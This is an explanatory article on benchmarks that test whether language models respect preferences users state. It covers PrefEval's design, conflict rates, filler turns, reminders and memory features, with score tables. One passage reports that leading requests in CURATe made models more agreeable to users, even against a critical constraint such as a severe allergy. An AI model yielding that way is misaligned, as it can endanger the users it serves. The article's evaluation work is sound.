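# Testing whether language models respect the preferences users state

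## What it means for a model to respect a stated preference

Preference following is a language model's ability to give answers that fit the likes, dislikes and constraints of the person asking. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its reply from the text it receives, which consists of the latest message, the conversation before it and anything the operator adds. Online shops and streaming services have long guessed their customers' tastes from clicks and purchases, but a person talking to a chat assistant can state a preference and will then expect the assistant to act on it.

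Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark PrefEval and opened with an example. A user tells the assistant "I don't like jazz" and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans. Jazz is one of the city's main attractions, so the default answer, the one a model gives when it has no information about the user, will probably include a jazz club. The remark about jazz is the stated preference, and a model that recommends the club anyway violates it.

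Nothing in the later question mentions music. The user said it once and assumes that once was enough.

Zhao and colleagues write a conversation as a series of turns (u₁, b₁), (u₂, b₂), … (uₘ, bₘ), where each u is a message from the user and each b is the model's reply. The preference p comes early in the conversation, and the question q is the user's last message, so q = uₘ. Unrelated conversation, called filler turns, can separate the two. The researchers score only whether the last reply, bₘ, fits p. Each basic test item pairs one preference with one question, chosen so that its default answer would probably break the preference.

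A reply can mention the subject of a preference and still respect it. "You may want to skip Frenchmen Street, which is mostly jazz clubs" respects the user's dislike of jazz, arguably better than a list with no music on it. Refusing to recommend anything would also keep the user away from jazz, but it wouldn't help with the trip, and PrefEval counts an unhelpful reply as a failure.

### Four abilities

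Zhao and colleagues break the task into four abilities. The first, preference inference, is working out from the dialogue what the user wants. This looks trivial for an explicit preference like the one about jazz, though it still takes some judgement to decide whether that preference covers a brass band at a street parade. Inference is harder when the preference is implicit. If the assistant offers four evenings out and the user turns down the two with live jazz, the user has revealed the same dislike without stating it.

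Then the model has to find the preference again, which may have been stated hundreds of turns earlier. The benchmark's term for this is long-context retrieval. The model can search the whole conversation unaided if it fits into the model's input, or a separate search program can help. This help usually takes the form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program searches a store of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Many such programs judge relevance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In PrefEval, the store is the earlier conversation, and the search returns the exchanges most similar to the question.

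The third part is preference following in the narrow sense, which means writing an answer that is relevant to the question and fits the preference once the model has access to it. A model can fail at this even when the user's stated preference is in its context. For example, it may open with "Since you don't enjoy jazz" and then recommend a jazz brunch two paragraphs later.

The fourth ability, personalization proactiveness, is the initiative to use the other three without a prompt from the user. It is the odd one out, because a model might be able to do all the rest and still answer the New Orleans question as if a stranger had asked it. Testers can get at this by changing what they add to the question. In the zero-shot condition they add nothing, and the model gets the question as the user would type it. In the reminder condition they follow the question with a sentence asking the model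 to take earlier preferences into account. If the answer improves a great deal with the reminder, the model could evidently find and apply the preference and had not done so on its own, which is what happened with several of the models that Zhao and colleagues tried. ("Zero-shot" has a wider meaning elsewhere in the field, where it often describes a model working without worked examples or without extra training for the task.)

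Most everyday complaints about forgetful assistants concern the zero-shot condition, because people who ask for restaurant tips do not usually remind the assistant to consider what they have said about food.

### Recall, instructions and the average rater

Three other kinds of test look similar but measure something else. The closest is recall. In a recall test for the same user, the question would be "Which kind of music did I say I disliked?", and the answer is "jazz". The tester can write that down beforehand as a gold label, a trusted correct answer that anyone can check a reply against. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known benchmark of long-term memory in chat assistants. It covers five abilities, among them extracting information, reasoning across sessions and reasoning about time. A simpler recall test is the "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester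 hides one sentence in a very long text and asks the model for it.

In a recall test, the question indicates what information the model should look for. The question about New Orleans doesn't, so the model has to connect the travel plan to an old remark about music. A model can therefore pass the recall test and still recommend a jazz club. OpenAI evaluates recalling facts and following preferences separately. *Dreaming*, its June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, illustrates carrying facts forward with an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure. The assistant does well if it recalls which camera, housing and flashes the person owns. The example for following preferences is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones.

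Respecting a preference also differs from obeying an instruction. "Suggest three things to do in New Orleans, and no jazz" puts the constraint in the message the model is answering, so the model doesn't have to infer it from earlier conversation, and it clearly applies. The two can overlap. OpenAI counts standing orders such as "don't bring up Stan again" among a user's preferences, and such an order is phrased as an instruction but keeps applying as a preference does. The main difference between the two tests is whether the constraint comes with the request or the model has to carry it over from earlier. The reminder condition is somewhere between them, because the model is told to comply but must still find the preference it should comply with.

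Respecting a stated preference also differs from pleasing people in general. Developers commonly tune models on human judgements of which of two answers is better, and many benchmarks score models in a similar way. If a hundred raters compared two New Orleans itineraries, they might well favour the one with an evening at a famous jazz club, even though it is the worse answer for this user. *PersonalLLM*, a 2025 benchmark, criticises existing alignment benchmarks because they "implicitly assume uniform preferences". It pairs open-ended prompts with many high-quality answers that users are likely to disagree about, and simulates a varied population of users with reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Because these simulated users never state their preferences, the benchmark tests whether a system can learn a user's tastes but not whether it would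 act on a preference the user simply stated.

A tester who confuses respecting a preference with recalling it, following instructions or giving good answers in general will probably overrate the model. A model can score well on all three and still plan a New Orleans trip full of jazz for a user who said they dislike it.

### Writing in the user's style

Before PrefEval, much of the work on personalization aimed instead to make a model write like a given person. The standard reference is *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of seven tasks. Each item has an input, a target output, and a profile made up of the user's past texts or choices. In one task, the input is a news article, the profile holds earlier articles and headlines by the same journalist, and the model has to write the headline the journalist would have written. In another, the model has to reword a tweet in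 the user's style.

Unlike the New Orleans question, these tasks come with a text that the real person wrote. Salemi and colleagues could therefore compare the generated headlines with the journalist's own using ROUGE, a simple measure of how many words and word sequences two texts share. With a small model trained for the task, the score for single words rose from 0.153 when the model saw none of the journalist's earlier work to 0.186 when a tuned search program picked examples of that work for it. The gain is modest, and the score is still low, perhaps because there are so many ways to write a headline.

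Style also differs from a stated preference in when it matters. A journalist's habits apply to every headline they write, so the model never has to decide whether they are relevant. A dislike of jazz is irrelevant to most of what a person asks, so the model has to recognize when it does matter.

LaMP tests style, but also something closer to taste. Three of its seven tasks ask the model to predict a choice: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a viewer will give a film, or how many stars a customer will award a product. The gold labels for these tasks also come from the record, because the researcher did cite one of the papers. A later benchmark, *LaMP-QA*, moved from short outputs to long personalized answers about subjects like lifestyle and entertainment, and had to compare several ways of scoring those answers against human judgement.

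### How assistants carry preferences from one conversation to the next

Both remarks in the New Orleans example could fall within one conversation, but users often state a preference in one chat and make a related request in another. Someone might mention being vegetarian in March and ask for a dinner plan in a new chat in June, when the model's input no longer includes the March conversation. Assistants use stored memory to carry preferences between chats. In its simplest form, this is a list of short notes about the user that the system can add to the model's input in later chats. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. A year later it added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it began replacing the older arrangement with a stronger version of that process.

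Users write very few of these notes themselves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. Of these histories, 65 contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched the message that prompted each entry for phrases such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases (4%). ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. A search for trigger words will miss requests in unusual wording, but Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* also found few requests in a larger sample, with signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of 12,112 entries from 766 users. Both results seem inconsistent with OpenAI's description of saved memories, which says that they relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember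 something.

Many of the notes concern preferences. Dash and colleagues sorted the notes by the mental states they describe, and about half described at least one. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. Garimella gives an ordinary example: "User wants concise replies".

ChatGPT's notes about users mostly follow what they said. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences, and found weak or no support for the remaining 9%. Some of that 9% may be sound, since GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. One participant typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a fair guess, but the participant might have been making a playlist for a friend, and the stored note looks the same as a preference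 the user had stated.

This matters for testing because stored memory adds a step between the user's remark and the model's answer. When a tester puts "I don't like jazz" into a conversation, the model has the user's own words. With stored memory, an earlier process has already decided whether to keep the remark and how to phrase it, so a bad answer in June may come from a bad note in March. Such memory is now common. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude adds topics to memory during a chat without being told to, and The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported that the feature is on by default for consumers on both free and paid plans.

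### A right answer that depends on the person

A factual question such as "Which camera does this user own?" has one correct answer, and a short program can check it. Nobody can write an answer key for the New Orleans question, because many different answers would suit a user who dislikes jazz. The model could suggest a day of Creole cooking and old houses, a boat trip through the swamps, or a museum and a long lunch, and these answers share hardly any words. None of the three would suit a user who loves jazz very well.

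Designers who write an answer key for preference questions end up describing the kind of reply the user would prefer. LongMemEval includes a category of these questions, and the software company Vectorize displays one on its results pages. In it, a user who feels nostalgic asks whether to attend a high school reunion. The entry under "correct answer" says this user would prefer a reply that draws on happy memories of the debate team and advanced classes and mentions the chance to see old friends, and might not care for a generic one. The entry does not say whether the user should attend.

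Checking whether a reply respects a stated preference requires reading and judging it, because word-by-word matching is not enough. Since human readers are slow and expensive, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and a description of what to check, and returns a verdict. The verdict is also model output and can be wrong.

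## Writing questions whose usual answer breaks the preference

Suppose the user who dislikes jazz asks how to get from the New Orleans airport to the French Quarter. A model that takes the preference into account and a model that has lost it will both describe the bus and the taxi fare. Both answers respect the preference, so the tester can't tell the models apart. The question about what to do in the city is a better test because it has preference conflict, meaning that its default answer is likely to violate the stated preference.

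### How conflict affects the score

Some simple algebra shows how much a score depends on conflict. Let v be the probability that a question's default answer violates the preference, and let f be the share of items on which the model uses the preference. Assume for now that the model always complies when it uses it. On the remaining items, a share of 1 − f, the model answers as it would answer a stranger and violates the preference with probability v. Violations therefore make up v(1 − f) of all answers, which leaves

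score = 1 − v(1 − f).

If a model that uses the preference on half of the items is improved to use it on 60%, its score rises from 55% to 64% when v is 0.9, but only from 90% to 92% when v is 0.2. The improvement is the same in both cases, but anyone who saw only the low-conflict scores would think both versions were good and hardly different. A model that never used the preference would score 10% on the high-conflict test and 80% on the low-conflict one.

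A test with low conflict also needs more items. Rearranging the formula gives f = 1 − (1 − score)/v, so a chance error in the score is multiplied by 1/v in the estimate of f. For a model with f near 0.5, a test with v = 0.2 needs about seven times as many items as a test with v = 0.9 to estimate f equally well.

Models sometimes cite a preference and then break it, so it is too generous to assume that a model complies whenever it uses the preference. If c is the probability that an answer complies when the model uses the preference, the score becomes fc + (1 − f)(1 − v). This ranges from 1 − v, for a model that never uses the preference, to c, for a model that always does, so a good item has a low 1 − v and a high c.

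The formula also treats v as one number, although v varies from item to item. Averages are good enough as long as the model uses the preference about equally often on high-conflict and low-conflict items. If the model uses the preference more often on high-conflict items, its score will be higher than the formula predicts.

### From 10,000 drafts to 1,000 pairs

To build PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues chose 20 topics on which people commonly ask chatbots for advice, such as restaurants, hotels, pets and working habits. They used Claude 3 to help write a description and subtopics for each. Claude 3 Sonnet then drafted about 10,000 pairs of a preference and a question, each with a short note on why the question is hard to answer without breaking the preference. The researchers later discarded most of these pairs.

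In one published example, the user says "I refuse to drive any vehicle that isn't electric due to environmental concerns" and later asks for a car that offers "both luxury and performance". According to the accompanying note, many such cars have traditionally run on petrol. In another, the user avoids beauty products containing silicones and asks for a daily makeup primer, which often has a silicone base. A third user never wears floral patterns and asks for fashionable spring dresses. The car example would also work in reverse if someone who avoids electric vehicles asked for the best compact city car, since a typical list will probably include an electric one. Plenty of people without these preferences would ask the same questions.

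The test doesn't use the notes, even in the judge's prompts, but they are still worth writing because the writer has to name what in the default answer will break the preference. A vague note is often a sign of a weak item. In one PrefEval item, a user with a phobia of birds asks for "a good, interactive pet for my apartment", and the only explanation in the note is that birds "can be recommended". A model that hasn't been told about the phobia will still pass if it suggests a cat.

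Human labellers then filtered the drafts with help from two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The labellers discarded questions that flatly contradicted the preference, questions that already agreed with it, and questions that lacked a detail needed to answer them, such as the location. The researchers also had five language models answer the questions without seeing the preferences, and prioritized the preference-question pairs for which the answers broke the preference more often.

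They also had a model rate each pair, after giving it 50 examples that people had rated. It rated the chance of violating the preference unknowingly as high, medium or low, which is a rough estimate of v. It also rated how much reasoning a compliant answer takes once the answering model knows the preference, which is related to c. If a user refuses to use ride-sharing services and asks how to get around Chicago, the answering model needs to do little more than mention trains and taxis. Recommending authentic restaurants in Thailand to a user with a severe peanut allergy is harder, because the model has to know or find out which restaurants can accommodate the allergy.

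About 3,000 pairs survived the filtering, and the researchers picked roughly 50 per topic by hand to reach 1,000. The paper's abstract also mentions 3,000 pairs, but that figure is the final 1,000 counted three times, because each preference is expressed once explicitly and twice implicitly.

### Measuring conflict with a no-preference control

Zhao and colleagues ran a no-preference control when they had five models answer without the preferences. Anyone who builds or reuses this kind of test should also run one on the finished items. The tester asks the same model the same question, keeping any surrounding conversation and deleting only the preference. The judge still receives the preference and checks the answer against it. The share of answers that violate the preference is v.

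In describing their procedure, Zhao and colleagues give no violation rate for the 1,000 pairs they kept. A fair estimate would require new answers, because pairs that happened to draw answers that broke the preference were more likely to be kept, so the answers from the selection stage would overstate the rate.

Those answers should come from the model under test, because default answers differ between models. Some models give longer lists than others, and a longer list is more likely to include something that breaks the preference. PrefEval's judge finds a violation if an answer contains any recommendation that contradicts the preference, unless the answer acknowledges the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict. If each suggestion had a 30% chance of breaking the preference, independently of the others, a list of five would violate it 83% of the time. A model that gives short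 lists could then outscore one that gives long lists without using the preference any more often. Default answers also change over time. A list of luxury cars from a 2026 model may well contain more electric ones than a list from a 2024 model, which would make the car item easier to pass by accident.

PrefEval's published scores allow a rough estimate of v, and by this measure the filtering worked very well. In the simple formula a score can't fall below 1 − v, so v must be at least 1 − score. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 8.1% and Claude 3 Haiku 7.5% with no reminder and 300 turns of conversation between the preference and the question. For these two models v is therefore about 92% or more, or slightly less if some of the failures were unhelpful answers rather than violations.

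This approach worked better on some topics than on others. Both models scored 1.7% on travel activities, which suggests that nearly every default answer there breaks the preference. On pets they scored 21% and 23%. Claude 3 Sonnet also scored 21% on pets when only ten turns separated the preference from the question, so it probably passed mainly because its default answers didn't include the animal or product the user wanted to avoid, rather than because it remembered the preference.

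Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) did publish a control of this kind in *Towards Natural Personalization*. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 1,300 preferences belonging to 100 invented users, with multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended questions about each preference. In their "Blind Test", Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, answered the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions without seeing any of the conversation. It got 56.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, where guessing among four options would give 25%, and 54.6% of the true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%.

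A model can score 56% on the multiple-choice questions without knowing any of the preferences, perhaps because the answer options reveal some of them. In the formula, v is only 0.44, so raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 would add about four points to the score. The blind test did not cover the open-ended questions. The prompt used to generate them included an instruction to make the usual answer conflict with the preference, but measuring how often it does would require a control.

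### Dislikes, exclusive tastes and mild likings

The type of preference partly determines how much conflict a question can produce. Guo and colleagues sort preferences into four types. A user with a relative preference favours one thing over another. A negative preference means the user rejects something but accepts everything else, while an exclusive preference means the user accepts only one thing. A user with a positive preference likes something without being averse to the alternatives.

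The type determines what counts as a violation. RealPref's judge rates how well an answer fits the preference from 1, a clear violation, to 5, using a scoring guide that differs by type. The table applies the guide to a trip to New Orleans, with zydeco, a Louisiana dance music, as the alternative to jazz. To score 5, an answer must also stay centred on the preference throughout and offer tailored suggestions.

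| Type | Example | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | "I prefer zydeco to jazz" | Only jazz | – | Both | Zydeco |
| Negative | "I don't like jazz" | Only jazz | Jazz among other things | – | No jazz |
| Exclusive | "I only listen to zydeco" | Only other music | Zydeco and other music | – | Zydeco |
| Positive | "I enjoy zydeco" | – | – | Only other music | Mostly zydeco |

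An answer that ignores a positive preference still scores 3, the same as an answer that offers both options to someone with a relative preference. A person who enjoys zydeco and gets an itinerary full of jazz and museums has missed something they like, but the model hasn't recommended anything they would object to. If the tester counts only scores of 1 and 2 as violations, v is zero for a positive preference, and the item can't distinguish a model that uses the preference from one that doesn't.

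Exclusive preferences, where the user accepts only one category, are the easiest to write conflicting questions for, because almost any varied list of suggestions will include something outside that category. For a negative preference, the writer has to find a question whose usual answer features the disliked thing. If the user dislikes jazz, a question about New Orleans works, but one about most other cities wouldn't.

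Relative preferences conflict with the usual answer less than they seem to. One RealPref user prefers traditional lodging, such as ryokans (Japanese inns), to modern hotels, and asks where to stay in Japan. A default answer will often list both, which scores 3, so the model half complies just by covering the usual range. The question writer could make the preference negative ("I won't stay in modern hotels") or count a mixed list as a failure, though the second option holds the model to a stricter standard than the user expressed.

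PrefEval seems to have reached the same result by selecting for high violation rates. None of the nine explicit items printed in the paper is simply a liking. Six rule something out, two favour one thing over another and one is exclusive.

### How items fail, and how to filter them

An item with the right type of preference can still fail if a model would give the compliant answer from common sense alone. Someone who dislikes fast food and asks for dinner ideas will probably get grilled fish and roast vegetables from any model. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring preferences to be "unique", so that a model couldn't deduce them from common sense. They also required preferences to be "value-free", meaning they should not always match what is healthy or socially approved. Their examples of acceptable preferences include enjoying fast food late at night and liking noisy places.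 The idea is sound because chat models tend to give wholesome advice, which satisfies wholesome preferences by default. But as worded, both examples are mild likings that a model could hardly violate. The no-preference control will catch such items whatever the reason for their low v.

A model can also guess a suitable answer from background information about the user. *ChildEval* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) pairs 29,000 invented profiles of children aged three to six with a preference for each child. The preference may align with the profile, conflict with it or be independent of it. The conflicting pairs can serve a similar purpose to PrefEval's questions, in which the preference conflicts with the default answer instead. If the profile describes a boisterous child who loves being outdoors and the stated preference is for playing outside, a model could use only the profile and still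 suggest a suitable afternoon. If the same child prefers quiet drawing, guessing from the profile leads to the wrong answer. The profile doesn't help a model guess an independent preference. A tester who reports the three groups separately can see how far a model relies on the profile. To find out whether the questions themselves are hard, they would still need to remove the preference and measure v.

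A question can also reveal the preference it is supposed to test. Guo and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an employer with unlimited sick days. "Which companies have the most generous sick leave policies?" is a bad question because a model can answer it well without having read anything else. In their better version, the user mentions only a move to Seattle and asks for a suitable company. They also reject a subtler case, in which a user who likes traditional lodging because it feels authentic mentions wanting to "fully immerse myself in the local culture", since that purpose points to the preferred kind of hotel. One way to catch such questions is to show a colleague the question alone and ask what the user probably likes. If the colleague guesses correctly, the question needs rewriting.

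The Seattle question has a different weakness, because the judge needs to know the sick-leave policy of every company the model names. Judging whether a dress has a floral pattern is much easier.

Some pairs of preference and question have no answer that is both helpful and compliant. If a user says they can't stand live music and then asks which jazz club has the best band, they have contradicted themselves, and a model that answers the question shouldn't be counted as ignoring the preference. PrefEval's labellers removed such contradictions, along with questions that lacked necessary details. A simple way to catch these items is to write one acceptable answer for each item before testing any model. Another is to test a capable model with the preference in plain view, or with a reminder to use it, and examine the items it still gets wrong. On PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 99% with a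 reminder and ten turns between the preference and the question, which suggests that nearly every item has a helpful answer that respects the preference, at least by the judge's standards.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar check, which they call the "Easy Test", on questions about implicit preferences. Human testers who saw only the conversation that reveals the preference answered 98% or 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, depending on how the user had hinted at the preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well, so the preferences in these items can be inferred from the conversations.

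The last kind of failure is a preference that nobody holds. Language models asked for thousands of distinct preferences will produce some strange ones, and more if they are asked for unusual preferences. One PrefEval user dislikes high-rise hotels and wants properties "no taller than three stories". Somebody may feel this way, but the exact limit reads like a test item. A low score on preferences like this would be weak evidence of how a model serves actual people.

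Neither the blind test nor the easy test can detect this problem, so people have to read the items. Guo and colleagues sampled 150 short character descriptions from a public collection, removed unnatural ones, such as descriptions of a couple, and kept 100 after a second check of the full profiles. They then generated 12 preferences per user and kept 10. To compare the resulting benchmark, RealPref, with PrefEval, they asked evaluators who had not seen their data to judge 100 pairs of preferences and conversations, one from each benchmark, without knowing the source of each. The evaluators found RealPref's more consistent and plausible in 69% of the pairs and PrefEval's in 13%, with the rest tied. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had newer models to generate text with. Both benchmarks are also synthetic, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely either one matches what real users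 say.

Human checking gets harder as a benchmark grows, and *ChildEval* has 29,000 profiles. According to the notes in its repository, models generated all of the examples and people checked them only for safety, without rewriting any. The items were meant mainly for Chinese children, and a language model translated them into English. Anyone using the data should first read a sample for plausibility, preferably in Chinese as well as English.

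### Trap questions and everyday use

One objection to this filtering is that selecting the questions models get wrong most often produces a much higher failure rate than users see in practice. Most questions to an assistant have nothing to do with the user's dislikes.

*CURATe* (2024), a benchmark in which users state critical constraints such as a severe allergy, strengthens the preferences that conflict with the constraint and makes the requests for recommendations leading. The designers had found that this made models even more agreeable than neutral wording did, though they thought the changes should not affect a model's ability to attend to the constraint.

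The usual reply is that such a test is a diagnostic and isn't meant to measure frequency. Guo and colleagues describe RealPref as a "controlled diagnostic benchmark" and not a complete simulation of user behaviour. The score formula supports this position, because measuring f requires a high v, and adding airport questions would only make the test less sensitive.

An invented example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose that 2% of a person's questions involve something they have said they dislike, that v is 0.9 for those questions, and that the model uses the preference one time in ten. The model would score 19% on a test containing only such questions, but in everyday use it would violate a preference in about 1.6% of its answers. PrefEval's finding that most models score below 10% after ten turns is therefore alarming as a measure of how models handle conflicts between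 a preference and the usual answer, but it doesn't mean that nine out of ten recommendations in everyday use go against the user's wishes.

The reply assumes, however, that f is a stable trait of the model, which a hard test only reveals. In *CURATe*, leading requests made models more agreeable, which suggests that wording also changes how they behave. A score from leading questions shows how a model handles pressure from the user, and the same model may use preferences more often when the question is neutral. PrefEval's questions are mostly neutral, so they are a better guide to ordinary requests.

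Neither PrefEval nor RealPref can show how often real questions conflict with stated preferences, because models wrote the preferences in both. *From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) cites research from 2015 and 2016 on digital assistants and mobile search as suggesting that a substantial fraction of requests are personal and depend on context. This is a fair argument for personalization, but it doesn't establish how often requests conflict with preferences. A request for a nearby pharmacy, for example, is personal in this sense but doesn't conflict with anyone's tastes.

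Guo and colleagues report that conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, average about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% run past ten. Users must therefore rarely state a preference ten turns before the question within a single conversation. Stored memory partly offsets this, because a remark from one short chat can matter in dozens of later ones.

Researchers could use donated ChatGPT histories, like those Dash and colleagues studied, to estimate how often a model's usual answer breaks a user's stated preference. They could collect the preferences each person stated, give a model that person's later questions without the preferences, and count how many answers break one. Running the same questions with the preferences included would show how many of those violations the model avoids.

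## Placing the preference in a conversation

A preference-question pair is only two sentences long. When a question about New Orleans comes almost immediately after "I don't like jazz", a model will often connect the two. In PrefEval, the models respected about 80% of preferences in that situation. The test gets harder when the tester builds a conversation around the pair. How much harder depends on the wording of the preference, the amount and placement of filler, and whether anything reminds the model to look back.

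These choices can matter more than the choice of model. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, averaged 99% on PrefEval with a reminder and ten turns of filler, but only 13% without the reminder.

### One preference in three wordings

Zhao and colleagues present every preference in three forms. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence and the assistant acknowledges it. The acknowledgement must be worded carefully, because a reply such as "Understood, no jazz" would state the preference a second time. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a training study that reuses PrefEval's data, uses the same sentence for every acknowledgement.

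In the choice-based form, the user reveals the preference by picking from a list. One user asks for a video game, and the assistant suggests *Undertale*, *Stardew Valley*, *Celeste* and *Horizon Zero Dawn*. The user picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* and says the others don't appeal. This user dislikes pixel art graphics, which the other three games have, but those three are also small independent games, so a model could reasonably conclude that the user dislikes independent games instead. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice doesn't guarantee the right inference, but they consider the error acceptable because the strongest method still scored about 90% early in the conversation.

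The persona-driven form hides the preference in a conversation of four to eight turns about something else. In one example, a school librarian planning a reading event asks about children's novels and a trip to a bookshop, and mentions in passing that they like places with a café that sells gluten-free snacks, "due to my severe intolerance". The later test question is about restaurants.

Guo and colleagues object that neither of these forms is very implicit. The librarian states the problem outright, and users in the choice-based form often explain why they rejected the other options. One user turns down three peanut snacks and adds that they would rather avoid peanuts. A tester who wants to compare "implicit" scores from two benchmarks should therefore read some of the dialogues first.

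Without a reminder, the six models that Zhao and colleagues tested on all topics scored between 6% and 17% after ten turns, whatever form the preference took. These scores are too close to what a model would get by ignoring the preference to show much about the effect of wording. The ten-turn scores with a reminder are more informative.

| Model | One sentence | Choice | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
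| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92% | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 69% | 72% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 93% | 76% | 85% |

The plain sentence was easiest for every model except Llama 3 70B, which did badly throughout. The harder of the other two forms varied by model. Wording mattered less as the conversation grew. After 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 55%, 55% and 56% on the three forms, so by then the distance had lowered its score far more than indirect phrasing had.

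### What goes into the filler

PrefEval's filler comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Zhao and colleagues removed problematic conversations and picked at random from the rest. Ten turns of this filler come to about 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), 70 turns to about 23,000, and 300 turns to about 100,000, roughly the length of a novel.

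Real chats make more natural filler than anything a tester is likely to write, but they come from other people, whose remarks may conflict with the stated preference. If one of those people asks for the best jazz albums of the 1960s, the model sees a user who dislikes jazz and then apparently wants jazz albums. A tester using real chats should search them for remarks on the topic of the question. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem in RealPref by having a model generate about 1,000 turns of small talk, factual questions and troubleshooting that reveal nothing about the user, which made the filler cleaner but less like real use.

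Filler also includes the assistant's replies, and in PrefEval other models wrote those replies for other people. A long run of impersonal answers may encourage the model under test to give another. In a side experiment that fits this idea, Zhao and colleagues spread more preferences, on unrelated topics, through the conversation. Claude 3 Sonnet, given a reminder, then followed the first preference more often. They suspect that several preferences together lead the model to attend more to each. If so, one personal remark followed by hundreds of impersonal exchanges is an unusually hard case, and models may follow the preferences of people who talk about themselves throughout a conversation more often than PrefEval's scores suggest.

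### How quickly the 2024 models failed

With no reminder, average accuracy across PrefEval's 20 topics fell from about 80% to below 30% within five turns. After ten turns, the six models' averages ranged from 9.7% to 17.4%.

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, below 10% at ten turns for most models. That figure fits the restaurant questions, on which eight of the ten models tested scored below 10%, better than it fits the average over all topics. By either measure, scores at ten turns were already so low that they could not fall much further. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 13.4% at ten turns and 8.1% at 300. If 8.1% is what it scores when it never uses the preference, the formula from the previous section implies that it used the preference on only about 6% of items at ten turns.

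A context window limit can't explain a failure this early, because all of these models could take in far more than 3,000 tokens, and the user's sentence was still in the input.

The researchers tested several stronger models on the restaurant questions alone. The table shows how often these models respected a preference the user had stated in one sentence.

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
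|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The small differences in this table mean little. The published restaurant scores move in steps of about 1.8 points, which implies 56 questions, so scores of 5% and 9% differ by only two questions. The 300-turn figures for GPT-4o also call for some caution, because the researchers write in the accompanying text that they skipped that test for lack of budget.

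The large differences are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, did far better than the others without a reminder, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the extra computation may make the comparison unfair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though newer and generally more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, did much worse with a reminder than the older model, which scored 96% on the same questions at ten turns.

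### Initiative and compliance

PrefEval's reminder is an instruction to "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". It indicates that the user has a preference relevant to the question, so the score with a reminder measures whether the model complies. Testing without the reminder also measures whether the model applies the preference unprompted.

With a reminder, o1-preview scored 98% at both distances, so 100,000 tokens of filler hardly affected its ability to find and apply the preference. Without one, its score fell from 50% to 14%. The added distance made the model less likely to apply the preference unprompted, even though it could still do so almost perfectly when reminded. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 91% to 5% even with a reminder, so at 300 turns a request to comply was no longer enough.

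A training experiment also suggests that models could already follow a stated preference but didn't apply it without a reminder, at least when few turns separated the preference from the question. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer questions with a reminder and no filler, then trained the same model to give those answers without the reminder, with up to ten turns of filler in between. The model had written the training answers itself, so it must already have been able to produce them. On topics it hadn't seen in training, the trained model did better without any prompting than it had before with the best of the other methods. Training with ten turns of filler also carried over to 70-turn conversations much better than training with less.

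The score without a reminder is closer to everyday use, but a developer who can add a reminder to every request may care more about the score with one. Always including a reminder carries a risk, because the prompts in PrefEval led some models to make up preferences.

### More elaborate prompts

Zhao and colleagues compared the reminder with three other ways to help the model. In self-critique, the model answers the question, writes two sentences on whether its answer respects the user's preferences, and then revises the answer. The chain-of-thought prompt shows five worked examples in which an assistant reasons from a preference to a recommendation. RAG adds the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question.

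These are the average scores for explicit preferences over all 20 topics.

| Model and distance | No help | Reminder | Self-critique | Chain-of-thought | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 turns | 13% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 70 turns | 8% | 87% | 63% | 34% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 turns | 8% | 55% | 22% | 26% | 70% |
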